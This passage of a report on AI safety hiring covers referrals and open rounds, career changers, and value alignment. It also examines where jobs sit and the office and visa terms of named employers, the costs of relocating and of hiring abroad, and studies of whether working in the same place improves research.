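Referred candidates may be more able on average than open applicants, because employees probably avoid recommending weak candidates. In the example, the two groups were equally able on average. A gap of 0.21 standard deviations in favour of referred candidates would eliminate the advantage of an open round at *r* = 0.5.

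Many open applicants may also not be serious candidates. If only 50 of the 500 were, the expected ability of the person hired at *r* = 0.5 would fall from 1.52 to 1.12, below the result for referrals. The share of serious applicants will vary by employer. MATS screened out only about a tenth of its summer 2026 applicants as clearly too weak, while some hiring teams have complained about large numbers of AI-written applications.

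But an open round may attract applicants with a wider range of ability. A 20% wider spread would raise the open round's result at *r* = 0.4 from 1.21 to 1.46, which is higher than the result for referrals. A wider spread helps an employer that hires only the best applicants, as long as it can identify them.

### Career changers and unfamiliar credentials

The 2026 interviews with career changers and hiring staff suggest that AI safety employers often find it hard to judge people from other fields. Three organisations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the community. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for.

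One person had about 15 years of senior experience with digital products, but organisations could not find a use for it. Another was told to show agency by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. In a discussion of the interviews, someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people in AI safety had told them former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound. The public health worker replied that people in their field constantly make decisions on new problems with too little information.

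Five people on the hiring side independently described values questions that mostly measured how familiar a candidate was with the community. The questions covered which events the candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they knew the vocabulary. Employers had also asked one person who matches candidates to jobs to look for "taste", judgement and a unique online presence, but they had no shared definition of any of these.

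An employer that doesn't understand outside credentials well can put career changers at a disadvantage even if it has no preference for insiders. Suppose an insider and an outsider both seem to be two standard deviations above average. If the employer's accuracy is 0.7 for insiders and 0.4 for outsiders, it should expect the insider's true ability to be 1.4 standard deviations above average and the outsider's to be 0.8. It will choose the insider every time, although the two groups are equally able. The employer could correct this by learning to assess outsiders better, but it has little reason to do so if it always has an insider to hire.

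The order of the hiring stages also matters. Suppose an employer has 500 applicants and first removes the 80% who know the community least. If familiarity is unrelated to ability, the expected ability of the person it hires falls from 1.52 to 1.25 at *r* = 0.5. The employer would lose much less if it tested skills first and used familiarity only to choose between the finalists.

Work tests can help outsiders only if they test the skills the job needs. One candidate's test focused on a different skill from the main one in the job description. Interviewees also gave eight accounts of experienced candidates meeting interviewers who were still learning how to assess work such as operations or communications. Some of these interviewers were early in their careers or relied heavily on AI-generated questions. A research organisation hiring its first communications manager may have nobody on staff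 who can recognise a good one.

These problems lead some people to give up. Seven of the career changers no longer felt able to invest in the move, and five had focused on building something independently.

The interviews are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Most of the career changers had volunteered to be interviewed, and the analysis did not separate those who had found work in the field from those still looking. The interviews included no comparison group of insiders, who also receive many unexplained rejections. Nobody independently checked whether the career changers could do the jobs they wanted. The five accounts of values questions are harder to dismiss, because those people were describing the hiring side's own practices and had no rejection to explain.

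### The dispute over shared values

People in effective altruism have long argued about how much their organisations should hire from within the community. In 2022, one critic wrote that the movement relied too heavily on personal connections. The critic argued that people find it harder to notice mistakes in their friends' views, and harder still to point them out. Organisations that run on personal trust are also vulnerable to anyone who abuses it, the critic wrote, and become less effective as the community grows too large for everyone to know one another. The critic accepted that an employer may want staff who believe in its mission, but objected to the assumption that only effective altruists do, having joined a nonprofit concerned with existential risk before becoming part of the community. The critic was least sure that effective altruism depends on connections more than other communities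 do.

A narrow network can also lack useful skills. *Hiring non EA talent pros and cons* notes that the effective altruism movement has more people with expertise in software and economics than in teaching or international relations, and more in research than in human resources. Several of the movement's organisations have struggled with immigration, legal compliance and staff turnover, which experienced outsiders could presumably help with.

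One hiring manager wrote that personal networks are a great place to find candidates, but that a full open round is more meritocratic because people form their networks partly through bias towards others like themselves. Still, no organisation can run an open search for every job it might need to fill.

Supporters of hiring for shared values argue that an organisation achieves little if its staff want to take it in different directions. One of them, who had run a small AI safety group, thought an organisation could either hire someone who broadly shares its values and can understand strategy, or hire someone else and severely limit their chances of promotion. That limit matters little for an accountant who will only ever do accounts, but much more for someone who might otherwise lead a team or choose which research to fund. The same person warned that a newcomer can't understand the field's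 competing views about AI by learning a few bullet points on each.

Another contributor distinguished context (knowledge of the field) from belief in the field's aims. Belief matters because someone committed to AI safety is less likely to leave for a better-paid job, and a long history in the community is some evidence of that commitment.

Critics reply that employers can test for these things directly. An employer can judge a candidate's reasoning by asking them to assess a research plan or explain how a safety measure might fail. The governance hiring manager who did not require familiarity with the community already hired in roughly this way. Supporters of value alignment often agree that identifying as an effective altruist is not what matters. One said that caring about evidence and wanting to do as much good as possible mattered more than the label, but thought that people with these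 qualities were much rarer outside the community and its surroundings.

*Does EA recruitment overly focus on skills to the detriment* argues for giving attitude more weight, because new staff can usually acquire skills more easily than the right attitude. Many organisations assess attitude late or not at all, yet most have far more applicants than they need, so they should be able to find people with both. This argument supports assessing attitude early, which organisations can do while still letting anyone apply.

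There is little evidence on how outsiders perform once hired. One person wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts. They made a spreadsheet of every major problem they knew the charity, which housed several effective altruism projects, had faced. They expected it to support their case, but found that outside experts had done worse than community members about as often as they had done better. This was one person's judgement of one organisation, but it suggests that professional experience doesn't always transfer.

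Whether referrals find better people may depend on how easily an employer can test the work. Another contributor had around 200 applicants for a job in which skill was easy to see, hired an experienced professional from outside the community, and was very pleased with her work. They thought general operations roles were much harder to assess, which may be why employers fill them with bright young people who seem devoted to the mission.

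Commitment is probably the hardest quality to test in a few hours. In other industries, referred workers quit less often, which gives some support to employers who look for commitment through their contacts, though those studies measured the effect of a referral, not of belonging to a community. Outsiders can show commitment in other ways. At least three of the 18 career changers had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter AI safety while supporting a family, which an employer would miss by checking only for participation in community events and programmes.

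## Where are the jobs, and which allow remote work or visa sponsorship?

Most AI safety jobs seem to be in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and the better-known employers mostly expect staff to come to an office. Many of these employers will try to sponsor a visa for a foreigner who is willing to move, but few routinely hire people who want to stay in their own country, so they can miss out on excellent candidates because of where the job is.

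### How concentrated the jobs are

When someone filtered 80,000 Hours' job board by city, 61 of its 112 roles in AI safety and policy (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) were in London, and the other 35 (31%) were elsewhere or remote. This rough count comes from an online discussion in which a jobseeker complained that nearly every suitable job would mean moving to the Bay Area or London. The discussion mentions FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that started in July 2022, so it took place after that, but its exact date is unclear and the figures are best treated as historical.

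Jobs that are open in more than one city make such counts less reliable. A job open in both San Francisco and London may be counted in both totals, so the share left for everywhere else comes out too small. In September 2026, for example, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden aims and deception, opened all its roles in both its London and San Francisco offices.

A much larger dataset covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 540 organisations that appeared on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026. It could give a better answer, but the published breakdown is by skill and type of employer, not by city. Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, placed 253 of the postings (7%), and the UK's AI Security Institute placed 215 (6%). Public bodies placed 386, mostly in the US and UK, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the EU. These figures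 omit jobs that employers never advertised, and one posting can cover several vacancies.

The 2026 counts by location cover the whole AI industry. *AI Hiring Geography* (unitedideas, 2026) put 48% of about 4,900 AI jobs in the Bay Area in the second quarter of the year, 10% in New York and 6% in London. Another 8% were remote within the US and 5% were remote worldwide. The compiler is anonymous, but the combined remote share of 13% fits with a larger count by the job site Fast AI Jobs. *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote. Here's Where They Hide* (2026) covers 28,414 open roles at 1,824 startups. Among startups that work on large language models and generative AI, only 6.2% of roles were remote. The site's 13% and 6.2% figures are minimums, because it treated a hybrid job in San Francisco as an office job.

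London's share of AI safety jobs in the older count was more than twice its share of all AI jobs in 2026. The years and job boards differ, so the comparison is loose, but London probably matters more to AI safety than to the AI industry as a whole.

#### Jobs, staff and research

Vacancies show where employers want to grow, which may not be where their staff already are. In mid-2026, Apollo Research had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe and was just starting an office in San Francisco. A few months later, its adverts listed the two cities equally often. Nobody seems to have counted the whole field's staff by city. By McAleese's 2025 estimates, the AI Security Institute employed about 7% of the field, which suggests that a single government body can employ much of a hub's staff.

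Published research is more widely spread than jobs. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research data, identified about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 40% had American authors, 19% had European authors and 12% had Chinese authors. Among the most cited tenth of articles from each year, 58% had American authors, 20% had Chinese authors and 15% had European authors.

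The most productive institutions included Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. Of these, only Stanford is in the Bay Area, so even American research is less concentrated there than the jobs are. But ETO defined AI safety broadly, including work on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and explainable models, so many of these researchers may not have the skills or interests that AI safety employers want. The figures also leave out articles published only in Chinese, and some articles didn't list where their authors came from. The figures show that people do related research in many places, but not how many of them would apply for a safety job.

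### How the Bay Area and London became hubs

Several of the organisations that made the Bay Area important to AI safety started elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to work on the problem, apparently began in Georgia. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving later grew, began in New York. One long-standing member of the effective altruism community said both moved to be closer to their funders.

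The same person thought the Bay Area would have become the main hub even if MIRI had been based elsewhere, because it probably has more research on advanced AI than any other metropolitan area. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Stanford and Berkeley all do this research there. The two explanations could both be true, but a funder can move more easily than an industry.

Shared offices then made the Bay Area more attractive to small organisations. In 2022, Redwood Research was running Constellation, an office in downtown Berkeley where people from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) often worked. ARC, which does theoretical research, later told applicants that its office was lively despite its small team because METR and Redwood worked there too. FAR.AI runs another shared office in Berkeley, with 40 members. A new organisation that joins one of these offices immediately gets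 desks, meals and knowledgeable neighbours, and organisations that join later benefit from its presence too.

London had Google DeepMind's headquarters, and in 2023 the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute there. Fellowships also helped organisations settle in the city. The MATS fellowship brought researchers to London for a few months, and one of its former offices became London's AI safety hub. Apollo Research said in a 2024 advert that it shared a building with the hub. According to its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advert, online in October 2025, its neighbour was by then the London Initiative for Safe AI, which provides shared offices.

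### What "remote" means in an advert

FAR.AI comes closest to letting people work from anywhere. Its *Senior Research Engineer* can work in Berkeley or remotely from most countries, if they are available for two hours of the Berkeley working day. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours was also open to remote candidates for a recruiting job if they could overlap with UK or US hours, although it preferred people in London, the Bay Area or Washington.

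Other jobs are remote only within a country or region. The job board on the Effective Altruism website listed a remote post at an organisation called Humans in Control that was limited to the US. Inference Jobs' *AI Safety Jobs in Islington, England, United Kingdom* listed a safety job at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, open to remote workers in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Of the 610 remote jobs that unitedideas counted across the AI industry, 377 were for people in the US, so someone in India could apply for at most 233.

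Some employers want staff in the office but will make exceptions. In April 2025, METR's advert for a *Senior Software Engineer* offered remote work to "exceptional candidates". Applicants can't easily tell whether they meet this standard, and someone who can't move may decide it isn't worth applying. A person who knows the employer can ask whether they would qualify, so the exception may help people in the employer's network more than it helps strangers.

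Hybrid jobs can also suit people who live some distance away. Anthropic expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time, and more for some roles. Someone might meet the 25% minimum by travelling to the office for one week in four. But for one London job, Anthropic wanted at least two days in the office every week, which would be hard for anyone living far from London.

### Office and visa policies in 2026

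The table compares the terms of eight employers. METR's come from adverts it posted in March (METR, 2026), and Apollo Research's come from *Careers at Apollo*. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, gives its terms in an open invitation, *Exceptional Talent, Global*. MATS's come from *Recruiting Lead* (2026), which is for a job on its own staff. Redwood Research's come from *Member of Technical Staff* and from its page on the 80,000 Hours job board, *Redwood Research*. The month in the table is when the terms were online, and other jobs at the same organisation may have different terms.

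| Employer | Terms as of | Office | Remote work | Visa sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (London role) | January 2026 | At least two days a week | Part of the week, with extra flexibility while relocating | Yes, but not always successful |
| Apollo Research | November 2026 | London or San Francisco, in person by default | Some days at home, with extra flexibility while relocating | Yes, for eligible roles |
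| ControlAI | November 2026 | London or Washington | No; the job is on site | UK only, for exceptional candidates |
| FAR.AI | June 2026 | Berkeley, optional | Most countries, with two hours' overlap | US, for staff who work in person |
| GovAI | September 2026 | London or Washington, strongly preferred | Possible for people who need it | UK and US |
| MATS | August 2026 | Berkeley preferred, or London | Part of the week only | Possible, not guaranteed |
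| METR (technical staff) | June 2026 | Berkeley, three to five days a week | Strongly prefers in person | US, likely |
| Redwood Research | November 2026 | Berkeley | None listed | US |

The table leaves out OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, so it represents nonprofits better than companies or government. Some of these larger employers also have jobs in more than one city. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* post is in London, and the AI Security Institute has offered at least one job in either London or Manchester.

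All eight employers may sponsor visas for at least some jobs, but only FAR.AI routinely offers remote work from abroad. GovAI will consider it for people who need it, so a qualified foreigner who can't move has two realistic options. Sponsorship doesn't guarantee a visa. Apollo Research promises in its advert for *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* to help a successful candidate find a visa route, but warns that sponsorship isn't available for every role or candidate.

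These organisations may also be unusual, because they are among the better-known employers in the field and several pay very well. An organisation with nine staff may never have sponsored a visa, and may be unable to spare someone to learn how.

#### Two offices in two countries

Apollo Research fills the same jobs in London and San Francisco, so someone who can't get a US visa may still be able to join in the UK. Until recently, Apollo had only the London office. Its insistence on in-person work has changed little since 2024, but it can probably hire from a larger pool now that people can choose between the two countries.

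METR and Redwood have offices only in Berkeley, so US visa problems are harder to avoid. But as a research nonprofit, METR expects to be able to sponsor H-1Bs, the main US work visa for graduate-level jobs, without entering the annual lottery that limits most companies.

A second office doesn't always help an organisation hire people who need visas. ControlAI has offices in London and Washington but gives visa assistance only to people it hires into the UK, so a foreigner without permission to work in the US could apply to join in London but not in Washington.

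#### Technical and non-technical jobs

METR's terms have been stricter for operations staff than for technical staff. In January 2023, it told people interested in future operations jobs that it expected to consider only those who could relocate and work in person. It also said there was a small chance it would sponsor visas for non-technical roles, but only for exceptional candidates. Both statements were still online in June 2026. In late 2024, METR advertised a Technical Recruiter job with a salary of up to $200,000. The job required at least half the work to be on site, and METR warned that visa sponsorship was unlikely.

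An experienced operations manager abroad may therefore have more trouble joining METR than an engineer would, even if METR needs both. Other employers are less strict about non-technical jobs. The GovAI terms in the table are for a hiring specialist, and 80,000 Hours accepted remote candidates for a non-technical job. METR's policy may exist partly because someone who looks after an office has to be there, but that applies less to recruiters, who can interview people by video.

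METR also varies its terms between technical jobs. It strongly prefers most technical staff to work in the office, but it was happy to be flexible about location in its advert for *Member of Technical Staff Cyberforensics*, online in August 2026. The advert doesn't give a reason, but employers may relax a location rule when few people have the required skills. If that happened here, METR may be more open to remote work for the jobs that are hardest to fill than its general policy suggests.

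### Where fellowships take place

Most fellowships take place in the same hubs, and at MATS the choice of mentor can determine the city. According to MATS's *Redwood Research*, fellows who work with Redwood's staff are based in the Bay Area. Someone eligible to join MATS in London but unable to enter the US would have to choose a different mentor.

Redwood also advises people who want a fellowship to consider Constellation's Astra programme. Constellation is the Berkeley office that Redwood used to run. The ERA fellowship is in Cambridge, about an hour from London by train. A fellowship can therefore introduce someone to employers but still leave them dependent on the same few cities for a job.

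Some programmes accept remote fellows. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent outcomes involving extreme suffering, has preferred its summer fellows to work from London but has considered people who could not relocate. It accepted one fully remote fellow the year before the jobseekers' discussion. Inference Jobs listed one part of Anthropic's fellows programme as remote in the US and two other countries. MATS's *Community Manager (London)* (2026) lists events for remote fellows among the duties, so MATS evidently has some too.

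Staff who run fellowships can have different terms from the fellows. MATS's *Research Manager* role, for example, allows remote work between cohorts. This could help someone who wants to spend part of the year near their family, but while a cohort is running they would still need housing in a hub and permission to work there.

### What moving costs a candidate

Some employers pay part of the one-off cost of relocation. METR gives staff a stipend for moving to the Bay Area, and Apollo offers relocation support and covers visa fees. Ongoing costs, particularly rent, can be much larger.

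Pay differences give a rough idea of how much more employers think it costs to live in a hub. For its recruiting job, 80,000 Hours offered $136,000 to $176,000 a year in San Francisco and $104,000 to $135,000 for remote work elsewhere in the US, a difference of $32,000 to $41,000. It offered £84,000 to £109,000 in London and £72,000 to £94,000 for remote work outside the US, a difference of £12,000 to £15,000.

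If tax takes 40% of the extra pay, the smaller difference leaves about $1,600 a month in San Francisco or £600 a month in London. This may cover the higher rent for a single person who shares a flat. A family that needs three bedrooms and full-time childcare could easily be worse off, particularly if moving from a cheap town where it owns a house. But 80,000 Hours may be matching local salaries as well as local costs, so the difference may reflect more than the expense of living in a hub.

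#### Partners and children

Losing a partner's income can matter more than paying higher rent. Suppose two people each earn $100,000, and one takes a $150,000 job in Berkeley. If the other can't work after the move, the household loses $50,000 a year before any rise in housing costs. At METR's lowest advertised technical salary, about $286,000, the household would instead gain $86,000. MATS offered its community manager in London £55,000 to £90,000, which would often be too little to replace a professional partner's income.

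Immigration law may prevent a worker's partner from getting a job even where there are plenty. An H-1B worker's spouse usually can't work in the US until the H-1B worker is well on the way to permanent residence, and an unmarried partner doesn't qualify for the family visa. The UK usually lets skilled workers' partners work. A couple might therefore be able to afford to move to London but not to Berkeley, even if the Berkeley job pays more.

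Children can make it hard for a family to move, even when money isn't a problem. Parents may not want to change a child's school before exams, or may rely on grandparents for childcare. A separated parent may legally need the other parent's consent to take a child abroad.

These problems become more common with age, so a location requirement probably excludes a larger share of experienced candidates than of recent graduates. This is awkward for AI safety employers, who say they particularly lack senior researchers who can supervise others. Experienced people do have some advantages, since they often earn more and an employer that badly needs one of them may make an exception it would refuse a junior applicant.

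#### Travelling for a work trial

Candidates may have to travel for a work trial or interview before they have an offer. METR reimburses travel and accommodation for its two-day trial, even when visa restrictions prevent it from paying for the work. ARC has used a one-day on-site interview after a three-hour test and a phone call.

In-person trials take up candidates' time even when their expenses are reimbursed. Someone who flies from Europe or Asia for a two-day trial in Berkeley may need most of a week away from their current job, and people from many countries must first get a visa to visit. If each trial has a one in four chance of leading to an offer, a candidate would need four trips on average to get one. Four trips would use up most of a year's holiday for many employees, and a parent would also need childcare each time.

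METR's work trials seem to have become shorter since 2023, when it invited general expressions of interest and hoped to finish with a trial of one to four weeks. FAR.AI still uses a paid trial of one to two weeks, but it may find another way to assess candidates who can't take part. It also hires remotely, so the trial need not involve a long journey. Apollo doesn't usually use a work trial. Its candidates have a screening call, do a take-home task of up to two and a half hours, and then have about four one-hour interviews.

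A fast hiring process can be difficult for people moving from another country. Apollo Research aims for successful candidates to start within three months of applying, and in that time they might have to do the interviews, leave a job with a long notice period, get a visa and find somewhere to live. Apollo's flexibility while people relocate makes this easier. But an employee who starts work before leaving home may need a legal employer in their own country for the first few weeks, which raises the same problems as permanent remote work.

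### What hiring abroad costs an employer

Employment law and tax generally depend on where a person does the work. If a Berkeley nonprofit employs someone who lives in Kenya, it has to follow Kenyan rules on tax, social security, paid leave and dismissal, so it can't simply add them to its US payroll. Hiring someone elsewhere in the US can also create paperwork, because the employer may have to register for payroll taxes in another state. These requirements may be why many remote jobs are limited to one country.

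#### Three ways to employ someone

An organisation can set up its own legal entity in the worker's country. It then has to register with the authorities, run a local payroll and comply with local law. This makes sense if it plans to employ many people there, but it is a lot of administration to employ one researcher.

An organisation can hire someone in another country through an employer of record, a company that already has an entity there and legally employs the worker on the organisation's behalf. The employer of record signs the employment contract, pays the salary, deducts tax and provides the benefits that local law requires. The organisation chooses the worker, directs their daily work, and pays an invoice covering the salary, the employer's contributions and a fee. FAR.AI uses this arrangement for senior research engineers hired outside the US.

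The organisation can also hire the person as an independent contractor, who sends invoices and handles their own tax. This is the simplest method and works well for a short project, but it is riskier for a full-time job. If the organisation sets the person's hours and supervises them like staff, the authorities may classify the contractor as an employee and demand unpaid tax and contributions. The contractor may also lack sick pay, parental leave and protection from sudden dismissal.

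An employer of record often charges several hundred dollars a month for each worker. At an assumed $600 a month, the fee would be $7,200 a year, or about 3% to 5% of the $150,000 to $250,000 salary that FAR.AI offers. The hiring organisation must also pay any social security contributions due in the worker's country, which vary widely and may exceed the fee. But it doesn't have to pay for a relocation or a work visa, and may pay a lower salary. 80,000 Hours would pay a remote worker outside the US at least £12,000 a year less than it would pay the same person in London.

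The fee is unlikely to stop an organisation from hiring a well-paid researcher abroad. For a small team, the time needed to learn how the arrangement works may be a bigger obstacle, especially the first time. An organisation that hires ten people abroad can spread that effort across all of them.

Hiring abroad can also expose an organisation to corporate tax, because a worker who negotiates and signs contracts in another country may give the employer a taxable presence there. This is a greater concern for Apollo, which sells a product that monitors AI agents, than for a nonprofit whose researcher abroad only writes papers. But a charity's tax exemption may not apply abroad, so the charity may still have to register and file returns there.

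#### Time zones

A short overlap requirement can still exclude people, depending on where they live. A 9-to-5 day in Berkeley runs from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. in London for most of the year, so someone there could meet FAR.AI's two-hour requirement by working until 7 p.m. In India during the northern summer, the Berkeley day runs from 9.30 p.m. to 5.30 a.m., so the same job would require late evenings or very early mornings. Sydney is easier, because the last two hours of the Berkeley day fall between 8 a.m. and 10 a.m. the next day.

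The amount of time-zone overlap required also depends on the job. FAR.AI has asked for at least five hours' overlap with US Pacific time from a remote recruiter, who has to arrange interviews and talk to hiring managers. A recruiter in London would have to work until about 10 p.m. An engineer can do more of the work alone, although a junior one who gets stuck may lose most of a day waiting for a supervisor to start work. Employers that are short of supervisors may therefore be reluctant to hire junior staff far away, even when they would accept a senior person in the same place.

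#### Data security

Some AI safety staff work with unreleased models or confidential information from AI companies. If an outsider got access to either, the company might stop cooperating with the employer. Security is also a major concern for AI companies, which asked for information security skills in 314 of their 645 postings in the 2023–2026 job-board data.

A remote worker needs at least a laptop the employer can manage, an encrypted connection, and access to only the systems their job requires. Even then, other people in the home may see the screen, a thief or border official may take the laptop, and a foreign government may pressure a worker who lives under its laws. Contracts or export rules may also restrict what people in certain countries can access. A job that involves a company's unreleased model may be much harder to do remotely than one that uses public models.

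Many employers already accept some of the security risks of remote work. METR's technical staff are in the office three to five days a week, so some can work elsewhere for up to two days. METR was also hiring an engineer to manage staff devices, user accounts and secure network connections, and a remote worker in the same country could use much the same systems. Security may be a good reason to rule out remote work for certain tasks or from certain countries, but it is a weaker reason to require everyone to live near Berkeley when some staff can already work from home for part of the week.

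## Does working in the same place produce better research?

Working near colleagues probably helps junior staff learn, and research teams based in one city seem to make more breakthroughs than teams spread across several. The evidence that experienced people do better work in an office is weaker. The main studies cover software engineers, inventors and academics, so they are only a rough guide to AI safety. Most also compare similar people in different settings, whereas an employer has to choose between different people.

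### The case for working in person

Employers have four main reasons to want their researchers in one office. A junior researcher who gets stuck can ask the person at the next desk. People who eat lunch together hear about problems and methods they wouldn't have thought to ask about. Colleagues who see each other often may come to trust each other sooner, which makes it easier to admit a mistake or criticise a plan. Confidential information is also easier to protect in one building, though how much this matters depends on the task and can't be judged from studies of output.

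Mentoring may be especially valuable in AI safety because few people in the field can supervise others. Informal conversation may also matter more than in other fields, because many of the problems are poorly defined and researchers have to work out together what to study.

### Mentoring

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) has some of the most detailed evidence on mentoring. It covers software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Some engineers at the firm's headquarters sat with their whole team, while others had teammates in a second building ten minutes' walk away. When the firm closed its offices in 2020, everyone became remote, so any benefit of sitting together should have disappeared. The researchers measured that benefit by how much the gap between the two groups shrank. This method removes any fixed differences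 between the groups, but it works only if they would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Engineers at the firm review each other's code before it goes live. The data on the office closures cover 1,055 engineers and about 174,000 review comments. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each program than those on split teams. Losing that proximity reduced the comments they received by about 1.5 per program, or 18.3%. Feedback from people outside the team did not change in this way, which suggests that seating, rather than the kind of project, caused the difference. The researchers also trained a model on outside engineers' ratings to identify useful comments, and a disproportionate share of these were among the comments lost.

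Code quality also improved. After the firm told staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates were all based at the same site were 1.4 percentage points less likely than those with distant teammates to introduce a serious bug, which happened in 3.5% of programs overall. They were also 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone later deleted, which happened in about 15% of programs. Younger and newer engineers improved about twice as much as the average.

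Some of the benefit of sitting together lasted. While everyone was working from home, engineers who had previously sat with their teams still wrote better code than those who had not. An employer might therefore get much of the value of an office by training new staff there before letting them work elsewhere. A foreign recruit would still need permission to enter the country for the training.

This mentoring took up senior staff's time. Before the offices closed, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code-base than those on split teams, at a time when a typical engineer wrote about two. The gap disappeared after the closures. After the three-day rule began, engineers on same-site teams wrote 11.7% fewer programs than those on distributed teams, and the drop came from experienced staff. When the researchers presented their findings at the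 firm, one senior engineer said she had felt more productive at home but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

An AI safety organisation faces the same choice between a senior researcher's own work and the training of junior staff. The independent researchers whom employers most want may gain little from sitting near colleagues. At the retailer, proximity made no detectable difference to the feedback received by engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm. But junior staff could still be worse off without these researchers nearby to help them.

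Over half of the engineers the retailer hired were under 29 both before its offices closed and after they reopened, compared with less than a third during the closures. When it could not easily teach new engineers, it seems to have hired people who already had the skills. An AI safety employer could keep its office rule for junior jobs and relax it for senior ones.

When they stopped sitting with their teams, women lost 38.9% of the comments they received per program, compared with 13.1% for men. Women also began asking fewer people for reviews, while men asked about as many as before. A remote employer could reduce this problem by assigning reviewers instead of leaving junior staff to find their own.

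These results come from one firm, where the engineers' average age was 29 and their average tenure was only 1.4 years. Code review is fairly similar to the engineering work in AI safety, such as building tests for models. Advice about which research question to pursue is harder to count. An engineer who writes fewer programs may also be doing more valuable work.

### New ideas

Distance may do more harm when a team is choosing what to work on. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread across cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams working in one place, across all fields, periods and team sizes.

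Researchers often use citations to identify this kind of breakthrough. If later papers cite a discovery but no longer cite the work it was based on, the discovery has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, the discovery has probably extended the earlier work.

Lin and colleagues also found that members of remote teams were less likely to develop ideas and design research together when the knowledge involved was tacit, meaning hard to write down. For example, a researcher may sense that an experiment will fail but be unable to explain why in a message. This finding supports employers who think conceptual work suffers at a distance.

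The comparison doesn't prove that distance caused the difference. Scientists may form remote teams when a project needs data or specialists from several places, and such projects may be more likely to extend existing work than to replace it. Many of these teams probably also included people from different universities who each had other projects. A remote employee who works with the same team every day might do better.

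If distance does cause the difference, it should matter most for the few people who set an organisation's research direction, and less for an engineer who builds what the team has already designed. Occasional visits might also help, since a team could meet to plan its research and then do the work from different cities.

### Large clusters

The claim that hubs make people more productive applies to whole cities, not just offices. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) tested this claim using records of 109,846 American inventors. It defines a cluster as the inventors in one city who work in the same research field. In computer science, the ten largest clusters had 69% of the country's inventors.

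Moretti found that prolific inventors filed more patents in larger clusters. The main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, which means that doubling the size of a cluster increases an inventor's patents by about 5%.

Two problems make it hard to tell whether the cluster causes the extra patents. Promising inventors may choose to move to large clusters, and something else about a city, such as a local subsidy, may both attract inventors and lead to more patents. Moretti compared each inventor with themselves over time, which removes permanent differences in ability, but people may move just as their careers are improving.

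To check for this, Moretti examined inventors who moved between cities. If cluster size matters, their output should rise after they move to a larger cluster, while a rise before the move would suggest that they were already improving. To separate the effect of cluster size from that of local subsidies, Moretti used changes in the number of inventors that firms employed in other cities. A firm that expands its research across the country will probably expand in any given city too, regardless of that city's subsidies. If patents also rise in a city that grows for this reason, cluster size is more likely to be the cause.

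Both checks contained errors. Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Investors*, showed that the analysis of movers did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving. The corrected version found no effect. In the other check, a coding mistake caused one city's figures to be subtracted from another's, instead of each city being compared with its own past. After Wiebe fixed this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant. A blog post, *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), reported in March that the journal that published Moretti's paper had accepted Wiebe's criticism for publication.

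Larger clusters could still make people more productive. Wiebe notes that the data may record some moves wrongly, which would make a real effect harder to detect. But Moretti's paper is now much weaker evidence that moving a researcher to the Bay Area would improve their work.

In the appendix to the comment, Wiebe also found that doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent, so the extra patents may be less important. Among the less prolific 90% of inventors, doubling is associated with about 2% fewer patents. Among prolific inventors, it is associated with 10% more patents in the largest quarter of clusters, a much stronger link than Moretti reported, but only about 1% more in the smallest quarter. If these correlations reflect real effects, a big hub would mostly benefit people who are already very productive.

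In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe explains that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, paid for a small extension of Moretti's work because that work was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its housing policy grants. Wiebe advises readers not to let Moretti's paper change their views on clusters much.

### Hybrid and fully remote work

There is better evidence for letting staff work from home for part of the week. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company. Hybrid work reduced resignations by a third and increased job satisfaction, without harming performance.

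Because the researchers assigned people at random, the result is unlikely to reflect a difference between those who like working from home and those who don't. Fewer resignations would also help a small AI safety organisation, since every replacement takes up a supervisor's time. But hybrid staff still have to live close enough to reach the office regularly, so the trial supports a policy of two or three office days a week but isn't evidence for hiring people who live abroad.

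Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson (2021) studied a closer case, in which American patent examiners could choose to live anywhere. Emanuel and colleagues list this paper among several studies of experienced workers, which tend to find that remote work increases the quantity of output. Studies that measure quality, particularly among less experienced workers, have less positive or even negative results.

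Patent examiners have clear tasks and can do most of their work alone. A senior engineer with a well-defined project may be in a similar position, while a new graduate trying to find a research topic is not. An organisation that hires both would have good reason to give them different location rules.

### How much better must a remote candidate be?

An employer could not decide whom to hire from a study of remote work alone, even a perfect one. The study might show that the average person produces 10% less at home, but the employer is comparing the best candidate who can come to the office with someone elsewhere who may be better.

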